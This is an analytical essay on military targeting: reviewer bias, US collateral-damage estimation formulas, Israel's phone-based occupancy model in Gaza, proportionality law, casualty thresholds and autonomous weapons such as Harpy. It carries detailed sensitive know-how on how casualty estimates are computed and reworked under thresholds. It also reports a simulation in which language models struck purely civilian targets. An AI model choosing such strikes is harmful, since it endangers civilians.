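Even a reviewer with enough time may find it easier to approve a target than to reject it. If she rejects a real rocket launcher and it fires on her own side the next morning, her superiors will know who rejected it, but she may never hear about the mistake if she approves a strike on a house with no fighters in it. An officer who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean towards approval, whatever she thinks of the software.

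The design of the queue can add to this. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results were the same. This bias should make reviewers reluctant to order a strike. But if targets in the queue go forward unless someone objects, letting a bad one through feels like inaction, and stopping it becomes the step an officer has to justify. Nobody seems to have tested this on targeting staff.

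Reviewers may also accept a machine's output because they are following orders, which is different from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that a command may instruct staff, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that senior officers are then at fault. The brief reviews reported from Gaza may be an example, since Abraham's sources said the army did not require them to look at the underlying intelligence. Better training for reviewers would do little to fix a problem caused by such procedures.

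Adding reviewers can lead to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. The analyst may expect the lawyer to notice any problem, while the lawyer assumes the analyst has checked the images and the commander relies on both their signatures. Suppose three reviewers catch errors independently. If each catches half the errors, together they miss one in eight. If each relaxes because of the other two and catches just 20 percent, together they miss 51 percent, slightly more than the 50 percent that one attentive reviewer would miss alone.

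## How expected civilian harm is estimated

People who review a strike also have to consider its collateral-damage estimate, but a photograph of the target won't show how many people will be asleep in the next building at two in the morning.

The newest public version of the US method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Its successor is classified, according to Defense Daily, so some details may have changed. The French forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), has its own method, which it presents as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction on them.

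### Drawing the hazard area

An analyst first confirms that someone has identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The analyst then outlines the target on an image, checks whether it also serves civilians, and looks for civilian buildings, protected sites and human shields nearby. Plants that could release toxic material need a separate hazard analysis.

The analyst searches a wider area around the target for some weapons than for others. Each weapon has a collateral effects radius, which allows for its blast and fragments, and for the chance that it strays from its aimpoint or that the staff have the target's coordinates slightly wrong. Engineers express each of these two errors as the distance that covers 90 percent of cases, and combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, errors of 6 and 8 metres give a total error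 of 10 metres.

The analyst draws this radius around the target to form the hazard area. If there are no civilian objects inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst goes to the next level and tries again with narrower assumptions. For guided weapons, the levels work like this:

| Level | What the analyst assumes | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional US weapon | Any of those weapons |
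| 2 | Any guided weapon of a broad type | Guided weapons of that type |
| 3 | One particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | A warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | That warhead with a delayed fuze |
| 5 | A number of civilians at risk | A strike at hours when the estimate is within the casualty threshold |

Much of the method's protective value comes from requiring staff to look for a less destructive way to hit the target before anyone counts people. The engineers also make the radii cautious by assuming the least accurate guidance system for each warhead and rounding up.

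A "low" result still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, someone standing in the open at the edge of the hazard area has just under a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. If 20 people stood there, the strike could seriously wound almost two of them on average, though the estimate would treat them all as safe.

### Turning floor space into casualties

If civilian buildings remain inside the hazard area after level 4, the analyst estimates casualties for each one:

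**Casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)**

The casualty factor for a building is 1.0 if any part of it lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. For example, a two-storey block of flats measuring 50 by 40 feet has 4,000 square feet of floor. Suppose half of that floor is in the hazard area, and the occupancy table gives five people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day (invented densities). A factor of 1.0 gives an estimate of 10 casualties at night and four by day, while a factor of 0.25 gives 2.5 and one. The analyst rounds the total up to a whole number. Moving the aimpoint a few metres could therefore cut the estimate by three quarters.

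If the threshold were five and the factor 1.0, the analyst would mark the strike "day attack only" and still rate it "low". If the estimate exceeded the threshold at all times of day, the rating would be "high" and the decision would normally go to the secretary of defense or the president. The worksheet doesn't separate deaths from injuries, so its estimates are harder to compare with later death tolls.

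The densities come from tables covering homes, schools, hospitals, shops, factories and other types of building. The tables give separate values for day, night and special occasions, such as a religious service. Staff can replace a table value when they have better information, for instance from watching who enters and leaves the building.

### Where software supplies the inputs

The 2015 instruction allows automated tools, but an analyst can also work through the whole procedure by hand. Other programs model how toxic plumes spread or how walls shield people from fragments, but neither they nor the automated tools have to use AI.

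The clearest documented use of machine learning is in the occupancy tables. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre that produces them, describes them as "machine learning and statistically-driven". An AI-assisted figure can therefore enter an estimate that an analyst completes with a calculator. Maven can also propose munitions for a strike, and the munition determines the radius. But there is no public evidence that an AI model produces the final casualty figure for American strikes.

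### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes the weapon works as designed. It doesn't count people whose presence staff cannot predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. It also excludes secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored at the target, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff consider them impossible to predict consistently.

The worksheet also has no entry for people who fall ill or die later because a strike cut off their electricity or clean water. Analysts treat power lines that serve civilians as protected objects, but if they can't avoid damaging one and have no other concerns, the estimate is still "low".

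When time is short, an aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a spoken "field" estimate instead of the formal one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method and say it can increase risk. Many guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target don't require the formal estimate.

An error in identifying the target can make the calculation meaningless. Staff use the worksheet to count civilians near the target, but they count people inside it only if they believe the building also has a civilian use or know of human shields there. If a database lists an isolated school as a naval building, the estimate could be zero even with 150 children inside, and a more accurate missile would be more likely to hit them. According to a footnote in the instruction, feedback from operations indicates that most collateral-damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

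Analysts must tell the commander about the additional risk when the imagery behind an estimate is 90 or more days old, a rule that might expose such a mistake. If the rule still applied in 2026 and staff based their estimate on the reportedly seven-year-old imagery of the Minab school, the commander should have received that warning.

### Inferring occupancy from phones in Gaza

In December 2024 The New York Times reported that the Israeli military had often used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians in Gaza. According to a summary in ThePrint, the model relied mainly on mobile-phone use, and the military rarely watched individual buildings extensively.

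Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains the procedure. The military split the territory into 620 sectors, each covering several blocks. Software used the signals reaching the cell towers to estimate how many phones were active in each sector. Officers compared this activity with the pre-war level to estimate what share of the residents remained, and then applied that share to the building they wanted to strike:

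**Estimated occupants = residents before the war × (phone activity now ÷ phone activity before the war)**

Suppose a building had 40 residents and phone activity in its sector has dropped to a quarter of the pre-war level. The officers assume that three quarters of the residents have left and 10 people are at risk. If only a quarter have left, 30 are at risk. The Times reported a limit of up to 20 civilian casualties per strike, according to Israel Hayom (2024), so the strike would appear to be within the limit when the true number at risk was well above it.

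A power cut could produce an error this large. If three quarters of the sector's residents are still there but only a third of their phones are working, phone activity falls to a quarter of its old level and most residents seem to have left. Gaza had frequent power and network outages.

The estimate for a building can also be wrong when the estimate for the neighbourhood is right. Suppose ten buildings each had 40 residents, and 100 of those 400 people remain. The model assigns 10 people to each building. But people often gather in large groups in wartime, so two of the buildings may hold 50 people each while the other eight are empty. The timing of a strike could make the error worse. If the army struck a house because a wanted man had just come home, his family was probably more likely to be there than the average family in the sector.

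The pre-war figures may have been inaccurate as well. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be Israeli data for monitoring evacuations, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. More than a quarter of Gaza's population had been born since that census. We don't know whether officers used the same figures to approve strikes.

Comparing the number of phones in an area with the number before the war will underestimate how many civilians remain if people without phones are less likely to leave. This is plausible for old or disabled people who have nobody to help them evacuate. Young children and many elderly people don't carry phones, but this alone need not bias the estimate, because they were missing from the pre-war counts too.

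The method, as described publicly, consists of a ratio and a multiplication, although people often discuss it together with Israel's AI systems. Israel Hayom's summary likewise distinguishes the AI system that identified targets from the phone-based models that assessed civilian presence. A more sophisticated model might have been more accurate, but it could not have determined who was in a particular building from the same sector-wide phone data.

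### Was a rough estimate better than none?

Statistical inference can be more accurate than ordinary intelligence gathering. During the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured and damaged German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put production at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. However, the mathematicians were estimating a national total, and an officer planning a strike needs to know about one building.

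Just Security expects that the Israeli military would defend its method by saying that better information wasn't feasible early in the war and that a statistical estimate was better than no data. This argument is reasonable for an urgent strike but much weaker for a general policy, because drones covered all of Gaza around the clock and could observe any building within minutes. JTA reports that the military told the Times it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used methods that "adhere to the rules of law".

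*Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (+972 Magazine, 2025) cites two intelligence sources who said the practice continued after Israel resumed the war in March 2025. They described evacuation tables in which "green" meant that no more than 20 percent of an area's population remained. If the algorithm put the evacuation rate at 80 percent, it cut the expected casualties for each house by 80 percent, often without anyone examining the house in detail. A house with ten pre-war residents would be counted as having two. One of the sources, who was working on an area of Khan Younis marked green, said it "clearly wasn't".

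In Khan Younis, an air strike hit the home of the doctor Alaa al-Najjar and killed nine of her ten children. Her husband later died of his wounds. The army said it had targeted "suspects" and that the city had been evacuated. Nobody has published the estimate for this strike, so we can't tell whether the phone model contributed to it.

### One number for many possibilities

Two buildings can have the same casualty estimate but carry very different risks. Say one always has ten people in it, while the other is empty three quarters of the time and has 40 people the rest of the time, because several families use it as a shelter. Both average ten occupants, but a strike on the second would exceed a threshold of 20 casualties one time in four, while a strike on the first never would.

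A commander who sees only the number 10 can't tell which building it refers to. If he could also see the range, he might send a drone over the second building and wait until it was empty. Sending a drone over the first building would tell him little he didn't already know.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognize part of this problem. They write that staff must never present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", and that commanders must hear about the uncertainties in the techniques used to reduce harm. But the standard result has no margin of error, only a level, a "low" or "high" rating, restrictions on the weapon, and a casualty figure for each period of the day. The statistical system behind the occupancy tables tracks uncertainty, but the worksheet has room for only one density at each time of day, so the range is lost before the estimate reaches the commander.

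A range could also be wrong. If everyone in a neighbourhood loses power, a model that doesn't know about the outage will produce a narrow range around the wrong number. If a school is misidentified as a "naval building", the range won't account for the children inside. Commanders therefore also need to know when the last image was taken, where the occupancy figure came from, and whether anyone has watched the building.

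### Comparing estimates with later counts

In December 2021 The New York Times published 5,400 pages of confidential Pentagon reviews of alleged civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The reviews include one of the few cases in which outsiders can compare an estimate of civilian harm with what happened.

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. American staff had estimated that the weapons would affect one civilian structure, a shed. The factory reportedly held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives, which blew up and devastated the surrounding neighbourhood. The Intercept (2022) cites research by two civil-society groups and Utrecht University estimating that at least 85 civilians died. A Dutch commission later estimated at least 70 deaths, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in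 Hawija Airstrike* (2025).

Central Command's chief of targets insisted in an email that this had been "a perfectly accurate CDE [collateral damage estimate] call" because the method excludes secondary explosions. He may have been right in that narrow sense, but the exclusion made the estimate useless for predicting the harm from striking a bomb factory. He also argued that nobody could have predicted the size of the explosion. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that planners could still have known that explosives were there and roughly how large a blast might be. The US Army's inquiry, *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, records that the CIA had noted the potential for collateral damage in the adjacent residential neighbourhood before the strike.

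The chief of targets also wrote that his staff had spent hours reworking the target to make the estimate "executable". The method encourages such work because changing the fuze or the aimpoint can save lives. But staff who are trying to get under a threshold will reduce only the dangers that the method counts, and it did not count the main danger at Hawija.

On 17 March 2017, the US-led coalition bombed a house in Mosul to kill two snipers. It chose a single guided bomb to limit the damage. According to an account on ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service, the coalition did not know that civilians were sheltering in the building or that Islamic State fighters had placed a large amount of explosives there. The bomb set off the explosives.

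A newer Dutch investigation examined a March 2016 strike on a building at the University of Mosul. American intelligence indicated that Islamic State members and their families lived there. By the time of the Dutch strike, the members appeared to have gone, and the bombing killed seven civilians from two families who were moving out. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that the casualty estimate and the latest intelligence were seven weeks old, which was within the coalition's limit. The analysts' calculations could have been correct when they made them.

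+972 Magazine learned of one strike on a school in Gaza that killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there. If any civilians there survived, the estimate was too low by more than a factor of three.

These cases came to light because something went badly wrong, so they don't show how often estimates are accurate or too high. Larger collections of death tolls don't show this either if they lack the forecasts. For example, Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) reports that the Times used a count of 136 strikes in Gaza that each killed at least 15 people. The army had agreed to accept many deaths, so some of those strikes may have killed as many people as it predicted.

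### Why weak counting preserves errors

The Pentagon says its method is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes, Defense Daily reports. Tests on a range can help correct the estimate of a weapon's blast radius, but not the estimate of how many people sleep in a block of flats in Mosul during a battle. To correct that second estimate, the military has to count casualties after strikes and compare them with the forecasts.

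The Israeli military rarely tried to do so in Gaza, according to Just Security, even though American officers and some of its own people had warned that the phone method was inaccurate. As a result, its officers could not measure the error.

The United States does count civilian casualties, but often from aerial video, which can't show people under a collapsed roof. After the strike on the university building in Mosul, the American and Dutch militaries both looked only at aerial video at first. Central Command still calls the report of civilian deaths "non-credible", although the Dutch have since visited the site, interviewed witnesses and apologized. Just Security quotes an internal US review of 21 cases in which investigators on the ground found civilian casualties. Aerial video had missed them in 19 of those cases.

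The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to three air strikes in Yemen. The units involved didn't visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the areas were contested. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents. For the strike near Saada, the report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, but the text below it lists 47 dead and 68 injured. If the text is right, the total is 132 deaths. The table doesn't include staff's predictions for any of the strikes, so outsiders can't use it to test the estimation method.

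The report includes an incident only if the military finds it more likely than not that civilian casualties occurred. If ten incidents each had a 40 percent chance of having harmed civilians, about four probably did, but the official count would be zero. The record can change later, as it did in 2025, when US Africa Command acknowledged a third civilian death from an April 2018 strike in Somalia after civil-society organizations supplied new information and investigators re-examined the footage.

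Better records could help commanders as well as civilians. Defense Daily quotes an argument that recalibrating the American model would give the military more freedom to act where the model overestimates civilian harm, and would correct the estimates where it underestimates harm.

But poor counts could push the correction in the wrong direction. Suppose staff forecast five deaths in each of 21 strikes, and ten people actually die in each one. If aerial video reveals the deaths in only two strikes, the records show 20 deaths against a forecast of 105. Engineers who trusted these records would conclude that the model overestimated deaths about fivefold and would adjust it to predict even fewer, although 210 people had died, twice the forecast.

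## How expected harm is weighed against military advantage

Whether a strike with a collateral-damage estimate of eight deaths is lawful depends partly on the military advantage expected from it. Eight deaths are probably excessive if the target is one lookout, but may not be if it is a rocket battery about to shell a town.

### The rule and its parts

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I bans attacks whose expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if they expect excessive harm, and must call it off if the excess becomes apparent later. According to *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), the ban also binds states as customary law, in both civil and international wars. Weighing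 harm against advantage matters only once attackers have a lawful target, so they may not bomb an ordinary school however large the advantage.

Expected harm is the harm an attacker could foresee from the information reasonably available. A strike may therefore be lawful even if it unexpectedly kills 50 people, or unlawful even if it was expected to kill 50 and by luck killed nobody. Lawfare explains that a commander who knows or suspects that civilians will be present has to estimate the harm.

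The advantage has to be military, and more than a vague hope. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of about 20 legal and military experts, excludes political and psychological gains, such as breaking civilian morale, in its survey of the law. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal argued that a target's value should be discounted by the chance of destroying it, so a one-in-ten shot at a general counts for much less than a sure one. The value of killing him depends on how his death would affect the enemy's next operations, not on what he did in the past, and it may be small if he is easy to replace.

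No number defines "excessive" civilian harm, and Israel's 2006 manual states that "there is no set formula" for weighing civilian damage against military benefit. Military manuals mostly give easy examples. Bombarding a village because of one sniper is disproportionate, while bombing an ammunition dump with a farmer ploughing beside it is proportionate. Gisel's experts discussed a strike on the Islamic State leader al-Baghdadi and two junior commanders that would kill around 15 civilians and damage a school, and one of them thought there was no straight answer.

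Judges try to decide whether civilian harm was excessive relative to the military advantage by considering what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. For a disproportionate attack to be a war crime, the Rome Statute requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive, so an attack can break the proportionality rule without being a war crime.

### What a casualty threshold does

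Gisel's experts described standing orders that required a higher commander to approve any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. In recent conflicts that number had fallen from double digits to single digits, and sometimes to zero. Some of the experts thought such orders went further than the law, because they hold up even strikes whose military importance obviously justifies the harm.

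Sending a decision up to a senior headquarters helps because the headquarters has more lawyers and more intelligence, and is less attached to a target that a team has spent weeks tracking. In War on the Rocks, a former American battalion commander recalls that strikes in Iraq were frequently cancelled under the US system of thresholds. But a coalition can get round such a limit by giving the mission to a country whose forces don't need higher approval, and the experts knew of missions where this had happened.

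A numerical threshold for expected civilian deaths can't replace the legal test. If the threshold is 20, a strike on one lookout that is expected to kill 18 civilians falls below it, though almost any lawyer would call the harm excessive. A strike expected to kill 25 civilians exceeds the threshold, but may well be lawful if it would stop a rocket attack that would kill hundreds.

A threshold for expected civilian harm is not a problem if someone still weighs the harm against the military advantage for each strike that falls below it. If nobody does, the only decision left is whether the estimate is below the threshold, for example whether 18 is less than 20, and a spreadsheet can do that. An armed force can therefore automate its proportionality decisions without building, or even wanting, a machine that judges proportionality.

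### The numbers in Gaza

The Israeli military has four levels of permitted civilian risk per strike: zero, up to five, up to ten and up to 20 deaths. According to The New York Times, officers in earlier wars with Hamas often approved a strike only after concluding that it would hurt no civilians, and they rarely accepted a risk to ten or more. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, an order made the 20-death limit standard. It covered strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters and on small ammunition stockpiles. Mid-ranking officers could apply the limit without asking a superior unless the target was near a sensitive site, such as a school or clinic.

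The six intelligence officers Abraham interviewed had described much the same thing eight months earlier. One said the fixed limit on civilian deaths for a junior militant was 20, and another said 15. B., a senior officer who had used Lavender, said that hardly anyone counted civilians in the first week. He said the limit then dropped to five, which made attacking "really difficult" because a family at home was enough to rule out a strike. Later the limit rose again. Nothing in his account suggests that the importance of junior militants changed when the limit did.

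The accepted number of civilian deaths was far higher for senior commanders. Officers told the Times that generals or politicians occasionally approved strikes endangering more than 100 civilians, including the October 2023 strike that killed Ibrahim Biari. Airwars estimated that this strike killed at least 125 other people. One of Abraham's sources said the army had accepted about 300 deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, which draws on accounts from 15 Israeli intelligence officers, also reports authorized deaths in "triple-digit numbers" for senior commanders.

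For comparison, Abraham quotes General Peter Gersten, an American deputy commander in the war on Islamic State, who said the limit on expected civilian deaths would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

The Israeli military accepts that its rules changed. It told the Times that the war was unprecedented, that Hamas hides among civilians and in tunnels, and that such conditions affect how the law applies. It denies replacing judgment with a fixed number. The IDF told the Guardian that it assesses advantage and harm individually for each target, and that such assessments "are not made categorically". The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* argues that Israel's earlier precautions went beyond what most law-abiding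 states do, and that doing less in a much larger ground war therefore doesn't show that it broke the law.

Raising the number from five to 20 isn't illegal in itself, and a fighter's death may have been worth more to an army preparing to invade than to one fighting a short air campaign. This argument supports a higher number for some targets, but not the same number for a lookout and a rocket commander.

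The dispute is over whether officers weighed expected harm against military advantage for each strike below the limit. Officers could still decide each case carefully under an order authorizing up to 20 deaths, and the Times describes officers who had to believe a strike was legal before approving it. Abraham's sources said there was no case-by-case weighing for junior militants. One of them, A., who served in a target operations room, said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". The Times verified the orders with officers who knew their content, so the evidence for the limit is strong. Only a few people have testified that officers skipped the weighing, though their accounts fit what others have described about the pace of work.

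In August 2014 Israel targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, at his home. Officers phoned neighbours twice and then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone got out, so the warnings saved the family but also let al-Najjar escape. On 10 October 2023 a one-ton bomb hit his siblings' house without warning and killed him and 20 of his relatives, one of them two months old. Whether killing him justified the deaths of 20 relatives depends on what he was about to do, and the military has released nothing about that.

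### The case against machine judgment

None of the accounts from Gaza describes software deciding how many deaths a target was worth. People set those numbers. Whether software could make the decision is a separate question, and the argument that it can't has three premises:

1. Civilian harm and military advantage share no unit, so comparing them takes judgment.
2. The advantage of a strike depends on the wider military plan.
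3. The law requires a responsible person's judgment.

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor supported the first premise when it wrote that the comparison is "between unlike quantities and values". It is tempting to picture a pair of scales, as Boogaard, in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, admits, but scales work because both pans hold weight. (There is one exception. If a strike prevents an attack on civilians, there are lives on both sides.)

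People often compare things that have no common unit, such as a higher salary and a longer commute. A commander who will accept five civilian deaths to destroy a launcher, but never ten, has set a rough limit that software can apply. The lack of a common unit means only that somebody has to set the limit, because it can't be found in the data.

Some useful comparisons don't require putting a value on a life. Under Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who can choose between targets offering a similar military advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Software can help by finding a second bridge on the same supply route with nobody living near it. The attacker must still determine whether bombing that bridge is justified.

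The second premise is true. Gisel's experts agreed that destroying an identical tank can be worth more in one conflict than in another. But this is a practical obstacle, which a headquarters could address by giving a language model its operations order and hourly updates. It is harder to find out whether the model's answers are good. Engineers can test whether software tells launchers from lorries because each test picture has a right answer, but they have no right answer to check against for a strike like the one on al-Baghdadi.

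The third premise, about who must answer for the decision, is the strongest of the three. Many of Gisel's experts thought decision tools should support commanders and never replace them. Sari's more permissive reading of Article 57 might allow more delegation. But if a system approves eight deaths and no officer can explain what the strike was supposed to achieve, it is hard to see who made the judgment the law requires. The premise rules out leaving the decision to software, though a commander could still make the judgment beforehand and let software apply it.

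### Are people any better at it?

The usual reply is that human judgments of proportionality are poor too. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply the rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the participants included 289 academics from 11 countries who specialize in law or the ethics of war, and 234 American and Israeli officers. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, reports that the experts did not reasonably converge on how many civilian deaths were acceptable, and argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance.

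The disagreement doesn't mean the answers were arbitrary. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon gave cases of targeted killing to 331 lawyers and legal academics and found that their judgments did respond to legally relevant facts. Experts can respond to the same facts and still disagree about how many deaths are acceptable. If the target becomes more important, one expert may go from accepting two deaths to accepting ten, and another from 20 to 100. Both would then accept five times as many deaths as before, but the second would still accept ten times as many as the first.

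An Israeli intelligence officer told Abraham that the casualty policy was so permissive that it "had an element of revenge", which cannot count as a military advantage. Software would be consistent and wouldn't act out of grief or anger, but if it applied the same policy, it would carry that revenge into every strike. This is roughly why Bo finds it misleading to compare people with machines, since the two now make targeting errors together.

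Using one table of values makes decisions consistent, but consistency is worth having only if the values are right. A table that is too lenient makes every strike it governs too lenient, whereas when officers judge separately, some will be too lenient and others too strict.

Software can help more with estimating harm than with judging military advantage. A better forecast of who is in a building improves the comparison, whoever makes it, and a commander who learns that 30 people are at risk instead of ten may cancel the strike. Gisel's experts were clear that such a forecast is a statistical aid and covers only the harm side of the comparison.

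### Two launchers

A commander could also set the values in advance. Gisel reports that some armed forces already do this crudely, with a matrix that ranks harm and advantage as low, medium or high. They don't strike when the advantage is low and the harm is high, and they refer some other combinations to a senior officer. People make these judgments when they fill in the matrix, while they have time to think.

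Suppose two rocket launchers of the same model are each parked where a strike would probably kill eight civilians. The first is loaded and within range of a river crossing that 600 troops will use tonight. The second has a broken axle and no rockets, and its unit is withdrawing.

A threshold of 20 allows both strikes, and a threshold of five blocks both. A matrix that lists rocket launchers as "medium" also treats the two strikes alike. A more detailed matrix, with entries for whether the launcher is loaded and what it can reach, would distinguish between them correctly, so the claim that preset values can never handle proportionality is too strong.

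Now suppose that at six o'clock the general cancels the crossing. The first launcher looks the same as it did at five, and the harm estimate is still eight, but destroying the launcher is worth much less because the 600 troops are staying where they are. A staff officer who heard about the cancellation would know to reconsider the strike. The matrix wouldn't change unless somebody had linked it to the crossing and then updated it.

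Preset values therefore depend on how well the people who set them predicted the circumstances. That is manageable for a narrow task lasting a few hours, such as suppressing a particular air-defence site during a raid. Preset values are poorly suited to a months-long campaign against tens of thousands of men, because the military advantage of killing each man will change and nobody will revise the values.

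### Language models choosing targets

There is little experimental evidence on whether current AI could do this weighing. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had three language models choose targets in simulated conflicts lasting 14 turns, and counted the strikes on purely civilian targets. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation (95 percent confidence interval 2.03 to 4.91), OpenAI's GPT-4o 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) and Google's Gemini-2.5 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69). These intervals are wide, so GPT-4o and Gemini may not differ. The region where the conflict was set made no detectable difference.

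These are failures of distinction, which comes before proportionality. They are a reason not to give such a model the harder task of judging proportionality, but all three models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The experiment also counted strikes on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military. Proportionality does matter for those strikes, but counting them can't show whether the model weighed civilian harm against military advantage well, because there is no set of correct answers to check its decisions against.

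### A thousand small strikes

Suppose an armed force carries out 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill two civilians. Each strike would pass a threshold of 20 expected civilian deaths, but together the strikes would be expected to kill 2,000 civilians.

An officer approving one of these strikes can reasonably hope that nobody will die, but the command can't hope for that across all of them. If the toll of a single strike typically differs from the average by about three, and the strikes are independent, the total will very probably fall between 1,800 and 2,200. By approving the policy, the command has accepted about 2,000 deaths, even though no signed form listed more than two.

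The law doesn't clearly require anyone to assess that total. In January 2000, in the Kupreškić case, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might break the law through their cumulative effect. Five months later, the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing replied that if each attack was lawful, merely adding them up couldn't make them a crime. The committee was discussing lawful attacks, while the judges were discussing doubtful ones, so the two views conflict less than they appear to.

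Some arithmetic supports the committee's view. If each strike kills one fighter and two civilians, 1,000 strikes kill 1,000 fighters and 2,000 civilians, and the ratio stays the same. But military advantage and civilian harm may not grow in proportion to the number of strikes. The first 300 strikes may break the enemy's units, after which killing another 700 scattered men gains little. The harm from each strike can also grow, because the later wounded arrive at hospitals that are already full. An officer who reassessed the advantage for each strike would notice some of these changes, but a fixed number of allowed civilian deaths per militant hides them.

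Many states have declared that they count the advantage of an attack "as a whole". The standard example is the Allied bombing around Calais in 1944, which made little sense by itself but helped persuade the Germans that the landing would not be in Normandy. Lawyers disagree about whether the "whole" can be an entire campaign or only an operation with defined limits. The ICRC holds that civilian harm must be counted on the same scale as military advantage, which seems the fairest approach. An army that justifies bombing one junior militant's home by the goal of dismantling Hamas's whole military wing should weigh that goal against all the civilians it expects to kill in pursuing it.

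Military policy can limit the total number of civilians endangered across strikes, even where the law doesn't. The Times found that an Israeli order issued at 10:50 p.m. on 8 October 2023 let strikes in Gaza endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. That would have allowed 25 strikes that each endangered 20 civilians, the most permitted per strike. Military officials called the daily limit a precaution to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at West Point, warned that officers might read it as a quota to fill. The command dropped the limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

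A daily cap has the same weakness as a threshold per strike, because neither 500 nor 20 is a legal test. But the order suggests that the command thought it could keep a running count. Only a headquarters can do this, because each targeting officer sees only his own strikes. The count would also have to be corrected as results came in. Gisel's experts noted that when results repeatedly differ from forecasts, commanders ought to adjust what they expect from later strikes. Over 1,000 strikes, forecasts that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low will mostly cancel out. But if each strike is forecast to kill two people and actually kills four, the running count will be 2,000 when 4,000 people have died.

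## What an autonomous weapon decides after launch

A headquarters that learns at six o'clock that a river crossing has been cancelled can still call off a strike planned for seven. If an autonomous weapon is already searching for its target and nobody can reach it by radio, it will keep following the instructions it received at launch. The harm a late change of plan can do therefore depends on how much those instructions left the weapon to decide.

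Lawyers say an autonomous weapon "selects" its target. The ICRC resists calling this a decision because it holds that a person always makes the decision to attack.

### From fixed coordinates to a search for tanks

People choose the category of target for all four weapons below. The weapons differ in who finds the individual target and who can still stop the attack.

| Weapon | Who chooses the category | Who finds the individual target | Who or what can abort |
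|---|---|---|---|
| Missile sent to fixed coordinates | People | People | People, if the missile has a data link |
| Drone locked on to an object | People | People, after which the drone tracks it | The operator, while the radio link lasts |
| Loitering munition searching for a radar signal | People | The weapon | The weapon, if the radar goes silent |
| Weapon searching for a visual class such as "tank" | People | The weapon | A supervising operator with a working link, or the weapon's own programming |

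A missile that flies to coordinates selects nothing. Staff have already chosen the place it will hit.

A drone pilot who marks a lorry on the screen and lets the drone steer the last kilometre has chosen the target. The drone may start following a neighbouring lorry in smoke, but that is a tracking error. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes weapons that only lock on to a target a person has chosen.

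Missiles that home in on radar signals show how small the difference is between this drone and a weapon that searches for targets. The American HARM missile normally attacks a particular radar that its crew has already picked, and has only a short flight in which to find that radar. Sari points out that if the crew lets such a missile attack any radar of a given type within an area, the missile starts to select targets.

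Israel's Harpy is designed to select targets after launch. It flies to an area set by its operators, circles, and compares any radar signal it detects with a library of known enemy systems. It can search for about two and a half hours, and its operators don't need to know beforehand where the radars are. When a signal matches, the Harpy dives at the radar without human confirmation.

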